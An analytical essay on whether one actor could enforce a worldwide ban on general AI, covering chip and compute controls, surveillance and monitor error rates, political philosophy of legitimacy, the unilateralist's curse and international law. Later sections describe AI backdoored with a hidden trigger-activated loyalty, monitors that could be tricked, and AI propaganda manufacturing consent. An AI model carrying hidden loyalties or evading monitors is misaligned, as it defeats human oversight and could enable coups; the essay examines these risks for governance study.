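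A monopolist with superhuman AI might do better by breaking into every computer on the internet to see what each one is running. But a training run needs no internet connection once the data are in place, so a careful group would take its machines offline, and the monopolist would have to search the premises to find them.

If even one forbidden training run succeeds, the holder would also have to police everyone who might run a copy of the model. The weights of the best published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and Barnett points out that nobody knows how to verify that all copies of a model are gone. If the model could spread from server to server by itself, even shutting down the internet might not stop it.

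### New chips, and why burning the old ones is not enough

Yudkowsky's "burn all GPUs" would destroy the existing stock, but the factories would start replacing it the next day. An attacker could destroy the factories as well, but engineers would still know how to rebuild them. In the discussion *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, a commenter estimates the resulting delay at about ten years, and would call that pivotal if AI were otherwise going to kill everyone within six months to two years, since researchers would have 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues similarly think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if all the chips and their supply chain were gone.

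If researchers kept up the threefold yearly gain in efficiency for those ten years, the compute needed would fall almost 60,000-fold, and the first new chips would be far more dangerous than the ones that burned. Progress would surely be slower, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Still, destroying the chips without stopping the research would mainly postpone the problem.

In Yudkowsky's fuller version of the example, tiny machines melt the GPU farms and then stay around to prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. He would count that as a pivotal act, because the ban would last until somebody chose to lift it. But it would not stop a builder who needs only one GPU, and others would look for chips that the machines did not recognise as GPUs. Whoever released the machines would also make an enemy of every government in the world.

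Stationing inspectors at chip factories would be a less violent way to control new chips. Production is the easiest of the four points of control because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, using machines and memory from a handful of suppliers. Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already in circulation, and notes that new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. Anyone evading the ban would have to stockpile chips beforehand or use larger numbers of worse chips from older factories.

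A rule that covers only data-centre chips inconveniences a few dozen companies and their customers. If a gaming card is enough to train general AI, the rule has to cover gaming cards and consoles too, which would burden everyone who buys electronics. Regulators would also have to tighten the rule whenever somebody finds a more efficient training method.

### Knowledge of the method

Byrnes has little hope of controlling the method. In *Foom & Doom 1* he calls regulating research on small experimental models "a hell of an ask", so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. Many researchers trying to replace language models describe their work as making AI more robust, controllable or interpretable. Byrnes thinks they sincerely believe this and will convince regulators. Campaigns against language models help these researchers, who can truthfully say that they don't like language models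 either.

He had argued in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) that a pause on giant training runs might make matters worse, because it could shift effort from scaling to the search for better algorithms. He proposes instead asking researchers to keep dangerous ideas to themselves, as people in most private industries do. He expects this to gain a little time at best.

Limits on chips would not stop other developers indirectly, by holding back their research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that a cap of eight H100s per developer could still have allowed half of them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also concludes that the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress. Both papers concern language models, and a brain-like method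 might need more experiments or fewer. But if the finished system trains on ten chips, its inventors probably won't need a data centre to develop it.

The United States has already tried to stop algorithms from leaving the country. *Restricting Dangerous Research* describes how the government classed cryptography as a munition in 1954, which made exporting it without permission a federal crime. In the early 1990s Phil Zimmermann put a free encryption program, PGP, on the internet, and activists printed encryption algorithms in books and on T-shirts. Officials told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, that he would have to register as an international arms dealer to publish his own program abroad. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court ruled that source code is a form of speech. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. A ban on general AI would have to prevent what it prohibits,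 and a reply under *What could a policy banning AGI look like* observes that the cryptography rules made exports unlawful for a while without preventing them.

Restricting AI would raise the same legal objections as the encryption rules did. The digital-rights group EFF, which fought those rules, also opposes restricting access to AI models. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) supports classifying dangerous AI research, but warns that the government might have to convince a court that misaligned AI poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. An actor with a decisive advantage could ignore the courts, but it would still have to stop people from spreading the methods themselves, as they did when they printed restricted encryption code on T-shirts.

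Nuclear secrets were easier to keep than a learning algorithm would be. *Restricting Dangerous Research* gives three reasons: without a leaked design, rivals could not easily avoid years of experiments; censors could recognise a sensitive figure, such as the critical mass of plutonium; and nobody could build a bomb without large plants. These barriers would not do much to contain an algorithm that ran on a few chips and that several groups were close to finding anyway. If the algorithm resembles the brain's, the missing piece might appear in a neuroscience paper whose author has never thought about AI. Censors would have to read neuroscience as well, and they could recognise the secret only if they already knew it.

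### The people who might use it

A ban is more likely to work if it comes before anyone has found the method, because relatively few people are likely to find it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could advance the frontier, although a definition that included all software engineers would cover tens of millions. The paper lists 28 measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, sting operations, monitoring software on researchers' computers and offices that ban personal phones. These measures would burden researchers, including many with no interest in general AI.

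Scher guesses that outlawing the research would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. Byrnes thinks general AI is probably 5 to 25 years away. If discoveries come in proportion to effort, a cut to 10 per cent would stretch that to between 50 and 250 years. This is the best argument I know that a ban could work even if training is cheap. But the holder would have to impose the ban before the discovery is made, and its own general AI may be that discovery. In that case, the holder would have to start by keeping the discovery secret, and its staff might leak it.

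People also evade such controls with a government's help. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and then ran a secret weapons programme for two decades that employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. A project to train general AI on a few chips could be a thousand times smaller.

Once the method is public, a list of gifted researchers is not much use, because anyone who can follow instructions is a suspect. The list also loses its use if AI systems learn to do the research. Scher notes that a secret project would then need only chips, and that a cluster of fewer than eight H100s is already "effectively undetectable".

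### Watching everybody

If the chips and the method are both widely available, the holder has to catch people in the act. Bostrom calls this preventive policing and illustrates it with a scheme whose parts have presumably ironic names. In this "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted sound and video, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and may ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them.

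Bostrom calculates that, at about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks it might save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. But he is supposing that costs will fall to that level, and he says that whether such policing works depends on how long the forbidden act takes, how visible it is and how easily an observer can tell it from innocent behaviour.

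A training run does fairly well on the first of these, since two months is plenty of time to send the police, but badly on the other two. A machine training general AI in a cupboard looks much like a machine rendering a film. The best time to catch the builder is while they are typing, because the tags would capture what they typed even if they encrypted it afterwards. But the tags would miss a misaligned AI that starts a training run by itself, because only people wear them.

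Bostrom acknowledges that the system could protect a despotic regime from rebellion or help an intolerant majority crush unusual ways of life, and that people who knew everything was recorded might become blander and more guarded. He also notes that the system would take many years to build, while the warning of a new danger might come only days or hours ahead. A government could build it early and leave it on standby, but he admits that even this would make oppression more likely.

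Public support might also come too late. Bostrom expects that after a few major cities were destroyed, people would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With general AI, there might be no smaller disaster to warn people before one that kills everyone.

### Ten misses

Any monitor makes mistakes, and they matter more when its target is rare. Suppose there are 100 million machines capable of training general AI, and 100 of them are running forbidden projects. The monitor catches 90 per cent of these projects and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other machines. It raises 90 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, and it misses 10 projects. Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. To get down to 100 false alarms for each true one, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 of the other machines.

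A rich state could afford to investigate the false alarms. If an inspector can settle one alarm a day, about 450 inspectors could deal with 100,000 in a year. But a two-month training run could start and finish between yearly checks, so suppose the monitor checks every month. That would produce 1.2 million false alarms a year and require about 5,400 inspectors, fewer than many city police forces employ. The greater burden would be on the people who own the machines. It would often fall on the same people, since a scientist's or keen gamer's computer that looks suspicious in January will probably look suspicious again in February.

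The ten misses are a much more serious problem. If each missed project independently had a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 65 per cent. Adding a second monitor of the same quality, and having inspectors follow up whatever either one flagged, would reduce the misses to one and roughly double the false alarms. This works only if the two monitors fail for unrelated reasons. Both would miss an unregistered machine kept unplugged in a cellar, and so would the monthly repeats.

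Scher describes AI reviewers that could do this monitoring without officials reading everybody's files. They would examine a company's code and report only whether it broke the rules, and humans would look at the code only after an alarm. This would protect trade secrets and private data better than the human officers in Bostrom's proposal would. The inspectors would need to know that the reviewer had seen the real code, that nobody could trick it, and that it was not itself misaligned. Chips could also be made to run only approved models. Scher compares this to the copy protection on films and software, which has a poor record.

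The kind of AI that Byrnes expects would be harder to monitor for two further reasons. First, monitors for today's AI are designed to distinguish training a model from using one, and Barnett warns that this distinction may blur. A brain-like system would keep learning as it worked, so a permitted system might grow into a forbidden one without a separate training run. Second, if the method is still secret, a monitor that can recognise it has to contain some description of it. Putting that monitor in 100 million machines would reveal the secret to anyone who took one apart. The holder could run the recognition on its own servers instead, but every machine would then have to send it a lot of data about what its owner was doing.

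### How long the ban would have to last

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. They suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have a multi-year record of success, experts agree that the methods work, there are strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a single project under worldwide monitoring is ready to proceed with caution. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

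Solving alignment would let the holder trust its own AI, but malicious owners and careless builders would remain. The ban can end completely only if P3 becomes false. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability closes when protection becomes affordable or when people lose the ability to cause the harm. If neither ever happens, the world stays vulnerable and the ban has to be permanent.

The delay from a pivotal act therefore helps only if somebody uses it to build defences, perhaps with the help of the holder's general AI. If some kind of attack has no possible defence, extra years of work will not bring the end of the ban closer.

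A long ban also has more chances to fail. With a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred. I doubt the yearly risk would stay constant. The holder would be withholding a technology that might cure cancer, and people with dying relatives would want to know why. Ordinary computers would improve unless the ban also stopped that, and neuroscientists would keep learning how the brain works. The holder would therefore have more machines to monitor each year, and the method for training general AI would become easier to find.

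## By what right one actor could forbid general AI to all others

A lasting ban on general AI would mean searching and restricting mostly people who had done nothing wrong. Under P6, the monopoly is a lesser evil, but that alone doesn't give anyone the right to impose it. The monopolist would still have to explain why it was entitled to make the decision.

### Lawful, justified, accepted

People who call a power legitimate may mean that it is lawful, that it is morally justified, or that those who live under it accept it. Beetham's *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) treats legality, justification and popular consent as dimensions of a state's legitimacy. Others use the word for only one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate if its people believed in it, whether because of tradition,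 faith in a leader or trust in its legality. The philosophers John Rawls and Joseph Raz ask whether the power is justified, whatever people believe.

A power can have one of these qualities and lack the others. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which required citizens to help return escaped slaves, was lawful but unjustifiable. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the UN Security Council's permission, and an independent commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". Crowds have cheered coups that violated the constitution and led to worse governments.

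A company that used its AI to destroy chips abroad would break the law of almost every country. This might still be justified if catastrophe were otherwise close to certain. People might accept the company's power years later or never, or the company might manufacture their acceptance. In a 2022 online discussion of pivotal acts, the alignment researcher John Wentworth mentioned AI-driven propaganda as a way to stop rival projects without angering governments, though he did not offer it as a realistic plan. A good enough campaign would produce the belief in legitimacy that Weber's definition requires. Beetham's test is whether people could justify the power in terms of the beliefs they hold, and the power would pass that test too if the campaign rewrote those beliefs. Once superhuman persuasion exists, acceptance is weak evidence that the power is legitimate unless people formed their views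 before the monopolist could influence them.

### The case for stopping everyone

The monopolist's best argument begins with the right to defend others. Each of the ten thousand groups imagined earlier has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, each group causes 80,000 deaths a year on average. By comparison, about 40,000 people a year die on American roads, which have some 240 million drivers, so an average driver causes one death in about 6,000 years. Nobody thinks you need a drunk driver's consent to take away the keys, and the people these groups endanger, like those a drunk driver endangers, never agreed to the risk.

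Most moral and legal traditions allow force in defence of others only if it is necessary and proportionate to the threat. Proportionality is easy to show if the threat is extinction, but necessity is harder. One reader of a critical essay on pivotal acts suggested that a leading project with safe AI could deploy vaccines against new viruses, or announce that it would shut down any AI that tried to harm many people. Either would break fewer norms than shutting down projects that had hurt nobody. If P3 is true, these measures would come too late. The monopolist's permission to use force, like its strategy, therefore depends on P3. If P3 is false, the monopolist has attacked thousands of people when milder measures could have handled any threat they posed.

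The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes offers a more general defence. He thought that without a common power over them, people live in a war of all against all, in which even the weakest can kill the strongest. It is therefore rational for everyone to submit to a sovereign who can protect them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the sovereign may come to power by agreement or by threatening people until they promise to obey. Hobbes considered both ways equally legitimate because people submit out of fear in either case, whether of one another or of the conqueror. He admitted that a sovereign can make its subjects miserable, but thought even the worst of that misery hardly noticeable compared with civil war.

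Hobbes thought the anarchy between states was bearable because people could still farm and trade behind their borders while their kings stood armed against each other, so he did not call for a world sovereign. Cheap general AI would remove that reason, because no king could protect his subjects from a small group on another continent. A monopolist can therefore use Hobbes's argument to justify a worldwide ban on others building general AI, and the argument does not require the monopolist to be elected first.

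Hobbes's argument also raises two problems for the monopolist. His sovereign can claim obedience only while it protects people, so a pivotal act that set off a nuclear war would lose its justification. Hobbes also held that a sovereign's main powers are inseparable, because command of the army is useless without the power to raise money, and subjects rebel if somebody else controls what they hear. If he was right, an actor that sought to control only general AI would soon need most of the other powers of government, and its monopoly would grow into a singleton.

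### Foxes and lions

John Locke answered this view in his *Second Treatise of Government*. People who hold it suppose, he wrote, that men are so foolish as to guard against polecats and foxes, but are "content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions". Locke argued that people form a political society to get a common judge, so that nobody decides his own case. Absolute monarchy does not provide one for disputes with the monarch, who remains in the state of nature towards his subjects, with much more force at his command. A subject can take a quarrel with a neighbour to court, but has no judge to appeal to if the monarch robs him.

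Locke thinks that where there is no common judge, anyone may stop and punish those who break the law of nature. The monopolist could therefore claim a right to stop a particular group whose AI was about to kill people. But this would not give it a permanent right to decide alone, and without appeal, who is dangerous.

A defender of the monopoly can reply that Locke's foxes do limited harm, and that living with a lion may be better when a fox can kill everybody. This is a fair reply, so Locke's argument alone cannot refute P6. But Locke thought people could avoid this choice by putting the lion under the law. That conflicts with P4, which requires an actor strong enough to overcome everyone, including any court that might rule against it. The two could be reconciled only if power were divided inside the monopolist, for instance among members of a coalition who could each stop the others from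 misusing it.

The ban also needs consent, since Locke held that nobody comes under another's political power without agreeing to it. He did not require everyone to agree to each decision, which he thought next to impossible, and he counted even travelling on a country's roads as tacit consent to its laws. By that standard, people who took the monopolist's medicines might count as having agreed to its ban. But Locke also stressed that people had always been able to leave one government and set up another elsewhere, and nobody could escape a worldwide ban by moving. He describes early societies that trusted one excellent man without setting conditions, and regretted it when he was followed by "successors of another stamp". The founders of an AI monopoly might be excellent too, but if the ban lasts fifty years, their successors will end up enforcing it.

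Immanuel Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), at first gives the monopolist more support than Locke does. He writes in a note that a neighbour who lives under no law injures me even if he does nothing, because he is a constant threat. I may therefore compel him either to join me under a common law or to move away. If general AI is cheap to train, anyone who trains it in a cellar is a neighbour to everyone on Earth, and moving away would not remove the threat.

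But the law Kant has in mind binds both neighbours. He defines legal equality as a relation in which no one can bind another without being subject to the same law. An actor that forbids general AI to everyone else while running its own fails this test. One that used its AI to impose a ban and then gave the AI up would come much closer to passing.

Kant also exempted states from the compulsion he allowed between individuals, because a state already has laws of its own. He thought reason pointed towards a world republic, but since states would not accept one, he settled for a voluntary league. He feared the alternative of a universal monarchy, in which one power absorbs the rest. He argued that laws lose their force as they cover more ground, and that the resulting "soulless despotism" collapses into anarchy. AI weakens the claim that laws lose force with distance, since software that inspects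 computers works equally well anywhere. It may also make the despotism more stable.

Pauline Kleingeld (2004), in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, discusses this danger of despotism in a state of states established by coercion. She notes that for Kant a state is a group of individuals who have organised themselves politically, and that its rights depend on theirs. An actor that overrode an elected government would therefore wrong the people who elected it. A dictator who had never represented anybody would have less reason to complain, though his subjects might still object to exchanging one unaccountable ruler for another.

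### What the monopolist would owe

Locke and Kant ask who may rule, while the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked when people may forbid an activity that is only risky. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) imagines a territory without a state, where people hire private agencies to protect their rights and one agency comes to dominate. That agency wants to stop people who haven't joined from enforcing justice themselves. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that Nozick allows this because private enforcement exposes everyone nearby to open conflict or the fear of it. But the agency must compensate the people it stops.

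On this account, anyone may protect themselves from dangerous methods of enforcement. The dominant agency has no special right, but only it is strong enough to provide this protection everywhere. A would-be monopolist could use the same argument to forbid general AI to others while admitting that it had no more authority than they did.

Nozick thought banning every risk would go too far, since it would rule out driving. Society can let people take many risks as long as they pay for the damage. This approach is poorly suited to general AI, because after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

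The duty to compensate matters a great deal because nearly all the people the ban stops would have been harmless. Of the ten thousand groups above, only about one would be expected to cause a catastrophe in ten years. Nozick's example is a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive but might never have had an accident. The people made safer by the ban owe this driver enough to make up for the disadvantage, such as the extra cost of taxis. Similarly, a hospital that would have used its own general AI to look for treatments has lost something valuable through no fault of its own. The monopolist would owe nothing to a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted the technology for murder.

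Nozick thought the dominant agency's least expensive way to compensate the independents was to protect them itself. The equivalent for general AI would be for the monopolist to supply what its system produces, including medicines, scientific results and protection from attack, for no more than people would have paid to get these things themselves. If it charged whatever it liked, it would be profiting from the prohibition instead of compensating people for it.

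States would be the hardest to compensate. A government without general AI cannot defend itself against an actor that has it, and the monopolist can offer only its own protection in return. Accepting that protection would make the government more dependent on the actor it had reason to fear. No payment seems able to make up for the loss of self-defense, so under Nozick's principle of compensation, the monopolist's right to forbid general AI would be weakest against the rivals it most wants to stop.

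### Planning to act alone

These arguments concern a monopoly that already exists, but an organisation would first have to prepare to take one, perhaps for years. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch thinks this preparation is itself harmful. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) discusses teams that hope to build safe general AI and use it to shut down all other projects by force. He counts hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware, and threats as force, even if no one is hurt.

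A team that plans to forbid general AI to all others has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions notice this and stop cooperating. The stance also becomes harder to sustain as the team grows, because staff come and go, and a new colleague with ordinary opinions starts to look like a possible traitor. If the team does get a powerful system, its members will feel pressure to use it before rivals can shut them down or defend themselves, which is when they most need to be careful. People at rival companies will hear of the plan from former employees. Fearing for their property and perhaps their lives, they will race harder and take more risks.

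Critch agrees that general AI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them probably will cause it. He denies that the first safe project must therefore attack the others. He argues that a company will have other surprising abilities before it has general AI, and that it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help to regulate the technology. He wants humanity to have devices that could destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for example with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he does not want AI companies to plan to build or use them.

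Critch's post originally spoke of "legitimate" global regulation. A reader objected that the word is used to dismiss things by appealing to status. Calling a home-made Covid test illegitimate, for example, doesn't distinguish between claiming that it does not work, that it has side effects and that a regulator has not approved it. Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback and changed the phrase to refer to a "broader base of consensual actors". The new wording makes it clearer that his complaint is about consent, and that he would object even to a team whose AI worked perfectly.

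Wentworth replied that demonstrations do not have the effect Critch expects. Gain-of-function research had already shown that scientists could make viruses more dangerous, and governments had not banned it, although everybody knows what a plague is and the research makes nobody rich. Wentworth thought aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for the hostility it provokes. He also complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting governments to act together. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act as if nothing had led up to it. Neither put numbers on his side of the comparison.

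Scott Alexander, who blogs about science and philosophy, took a position in between. He agreed that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act. But he argued that if a team finds it could destroy all competing projects, this is evidence that AI is advancing fast, that other teams are close behind and that regulation has failed, since it did not stop this team. He would therefore like a norm that good people who unexpectedly gain this ability should use it. He doubted that the norm would speed up a race, because bad people will seize power whatever the norms are, and good people should be content for any other good team to get there first.

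One reader answered that the discovery might mean much less, because an AI far short of superintelligence could perhaps wreck every rival project after spending a month finding a few flaws in common software. Alexander's argument also leaves each team to decide whether it is one of the good ones. He recognised that a team might act before it was sure of its own AI, but he thought ordinary cost-benefit reasoning could deal with that danger, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased.

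### A pivotal process

Two months later Critch set out an alternative. He accepts that the world may need to change course drastically, which he calls a pivotal outcome, but he objects to a single agent bringing this about in a single act. In his simplified example, the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company built it all and imposed it on everyone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed some of it. Critch thinks a process is safer because it does not change the whole world at once, and easier because nobody alarms others by planning to do so alone, though he does not predict that it will succeed.

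Yudkowsky asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He thought Critch's version sounded milder than "burn all GPUs" mainly because it was vaguer. This is a strong reply to the example, because a state that objects to the emitters faces the same coercion whether one company or twelve governments installed them. But the twelve governments would have had to persuade one another first, and each could switch off its own part if the others abused theirs. Such a process therefore addresses Locke's worry better than it addresses the refusing state's.

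Another defender of pivotal acts objected to making the subject taboo. The defender argued that even someone who sees only a 10 per cent chance that humanity will need such an act should want people to have thought it through, because a team that improvises at the last minute is more likely to cause a disaster. The defender also noted that "safer" can mean less risk from a product itself or less harm overall. When American regulators held up Covid tests early in 2020, they reduced the risk that a bad test would hurt someone, but more people came to harm because there were too few tests. A committee that slows down the most careful AI project could do damage in the same way. This argument is persuasive if a careless rival is a few months behind, but without such a rival, the delay does little harm and gives the team time to find its mistakes.

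### One mistaken optimist is enough

Alexander's question about bias can be answered without judging anyone's character. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several actors who all want the common good and can each take some step alone. Each estimates the step's value with some random error. If the step is harmful, most of them may see that, but it still happens if one actor overestimates its value enough. The outcome therefore depends on the highest estimate, which is likely to be further above the true value when there are more actors.

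Suppose a pivotal act is unnecessary, and each of five actors independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it necessary. The chance that at least one acts is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. None of them needs to be biased for this to happen. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many people could have introduced rabbits, and only one of them had to think it a good idea.

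Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position should hold back enough to cancel the effect. The actors can do this by pooling their evidence, demanding a higher estimated benefit before acting, or deferring to a vote or an existing institution. The table compares three rules for five actors, each of whom is wrong 10 per cent of the time whether or not the act is needed.

| Rule | Chance of acting when the act is unnecessary | Chance of failing to act when it is necessary |
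|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A veto creates the same curse in reverse, since one mistaken pessimist can block a step that everyone needs. Majority voting does far better than either extreme here, but someone who thinks that failing to act means extinction may still prefer the first row. If extinction is a thousand times worse than an unnecessary pivotal act, and the act is as likely to be necessary as not, the 0.9 per cent chance of failing to act outweighs the 41 per cent chance of acting needlessly. The dispute about acting alone is thus partly about how much damage a mistaken pivotal act would do, because the ratio is far below a thousand if the act could start a nuclear war or release a misaligned AI.

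Real actors' judgments are not independent. People who learned about AI risk from the same few essays may all make the same mistake, and then a vote among them would correct little. Who gets a vote also matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to take the step only because they thought it a bad idea and never developed the means. In the case of general AI, a vote among the leading developers would leave out everyone who had refused to build it and almost everyone the act would affect.

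One objection is that progress often comes from people who defy the majority. The paper itself raises the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that some extra boldness only makes up for too much caution, because people already hold back out of conformity, loyalty, and fear of prison, lawsuits or losing their careers.

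That may be true of scientists and whistleblowers, but it is less plausible of someone with a decisive advantage, whom nobody could sue, imprison or dismiss. Ellsberg had no power to stop people from arguing with him after he published documents.

### When only experts see the emergency

A monopolist might say that a vote is pointless because ordinary people do not understand the danger. Raz's theory of authority seems to support this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the theory, one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by obeying the first person's directives than by relying on his own judgement. Almost everyone has a reason to stay alive. If the experts are right about general AI, people who obey the ban act on that reason better than people who decide for themselves.

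The theory makes authority depend on the experts being right, and somebody has to judge whether they are. The case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat shows how hard that is even for the expert himself. As Bostrom and colleagues tell it, he realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in his colleagues, which started the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that America would use the bomb offensively. He was right about the physics but misjudged what other people would do, and the case for a pivotal act relies on the same kind of judgement.

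The actor could instead try to imagine how people would vote if they were informed. Bostrom and colleagues suggest something like this for cases where nobody can hold a real vote, but warn that people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. People convinced that the world is about to end will easily imagine that any informed person would agree.

The need for secrecy is also a weaker excuse here than in Bostrom's story of easy nukes, where explaining the ban would have revealed how to build the bomb. The argument that general AI is dangerous has been public for years, and a government can make it without describing a training method. Only the timing and means of a pivotal act need to be secret, because people would resist. In an appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, Kant calls an action that affects other people's rights wrong if its principle could not succeed once made public. A plan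 to disarm everyone by surprise fails this test. Kant adds that passing the test proves little about whether a very powerful actor's plan is right, since such an actor has no need to hide its intentions. An actor that already had a decisive advantage could announce its plan and carry it out anyway.

A short emergency can justify acting without consent. A fire brigade, for example, may pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading without waiting for the owner to agree. But the brigade leaves when the fire is out, while a ban on general AI might last for decades. An emergency might excuse imposing the ban without consent for the first few weeks. After that, the monopolist would have time to ask people and could no longer use urgency as an excuse for not asking.

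### Preventive force in law

Under the UN Charter, a state may not use force against another state's territory or political independence, with two exceptions. A state may defend itself if an armed attack occurs, and the Security Council may authorise force against a threat to peace.

Many lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. They usually cite the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for such self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Preventive force, against a danger that might arise years later, has much less support. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, saying the reactor would otherwise be used to produce weapons, the Security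 Council unanimously condemned the raid.

A training run in another country is further from an armed attack than a reactor is, especially if its owners want to cure cancer. A state might instead plead necessity, which can excuse a breach of international law if the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. If ten thousand groups are training general AI, disaster may be close to inevitable even though the danger from any one of them is tiny, and courts have rarely had to rule on such a peril. Necessity cannot excuse aggression, but it might excuse quieter sabotage, since lawyers disagree about when damage to computers amounts to force. A private company could not use most of these arguments,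 which are available only to states, and it would face ordinary criminal charges for breaking into other people's machines.

The safest legal route is a Security Council resolution, which can bind every member of the UN. It needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Nine governments could therefore lawfully forbid general AI to the other 184, whether or not those governments or their citizens accepted it. But the United States and China, the most likely rivals for the monopoly, both hold vetoes, so the Council would probably authorise only a monopoly that they shared.

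## How a monopoly could be abused, and how to weigh the two dangers

Even a ban authorised by the Security Council could end in tyranny, because the enforcer would keep its power long after the vote. P6 is the claim that this danger is smaller than the catastrophe the ban prevents. Testing P6 means asking what has restrained rulers in the past and how much of that restraint would remain once general AI exists.

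### The people who can refuse

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. The elected government fled and called a general strike. Workers shut down the city, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up within a week without a military defeat.

Rulers have always depended on soldiers willing to shoot, officials who carry out instructions, and workers who produce something to tax. A ruler can frighten many of them into obeying, but only with the help of other people who could also refuse. General AI could do nearly all of the intellectual work involved, and robots might do much of the rest. A ruler who owned enough of both could keep governing after losing the support of almost everybody.

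*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which a small group, or even one person, could use a monopoly on general AI to seize power. The simplest is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to a single leader. Human soldiers each decide whether to fire on a crowd, but copies of one AI would probably all act the same way, so whoever sets that system's loyalties would control the whole army.

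The loyalty can also be secret. A developer could train a system that passes every test and serves its customers well until it receives a certain signal, then obeys the developer. If a government bought military robots that ran on this system, the developer's chief executive could take control of them. Testers would struggle to find the signal by trial and error, because if it were a six-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there would be 10²⁴ phrases to try. They would need to examine the training records or the system's inner workings instead. A system with a hidden loyalty might also help train its successors and pass the loyalty on to them.

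The remaining way to abuse a monopoly is through exclusive access. The leaders of an AI project may have a system far better than anything outside it, and could use it to plan strategy, hack computers, design weapons or persuade voters. Conspirators have usually needed human allies with these skills, any of whom might reveal the plot, but a leader with a million AI advisers would not have to confide in another person.

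Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers write and enforce rules against such uses, look for hidden loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent parties. They also recommend that governments buy the AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. But a monopolist could not share its best systems with outsiders without giving up the monopoly. If P4 is true, it has to prevent all outsiders from having an AI that could resist its own. It could share its best systems only within the monopoly, for example among the states in a coalition.

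### How tyrannies have ended

The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years before Vietnam invaded and drove them out. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, attributes the fall of such regimes to outside enemies, resistance at home and changes that followed a leader's death. In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan writes that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. He emphasises the changes that followed a leader's death. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed its controls under Deng Xiaoping after Mao died.

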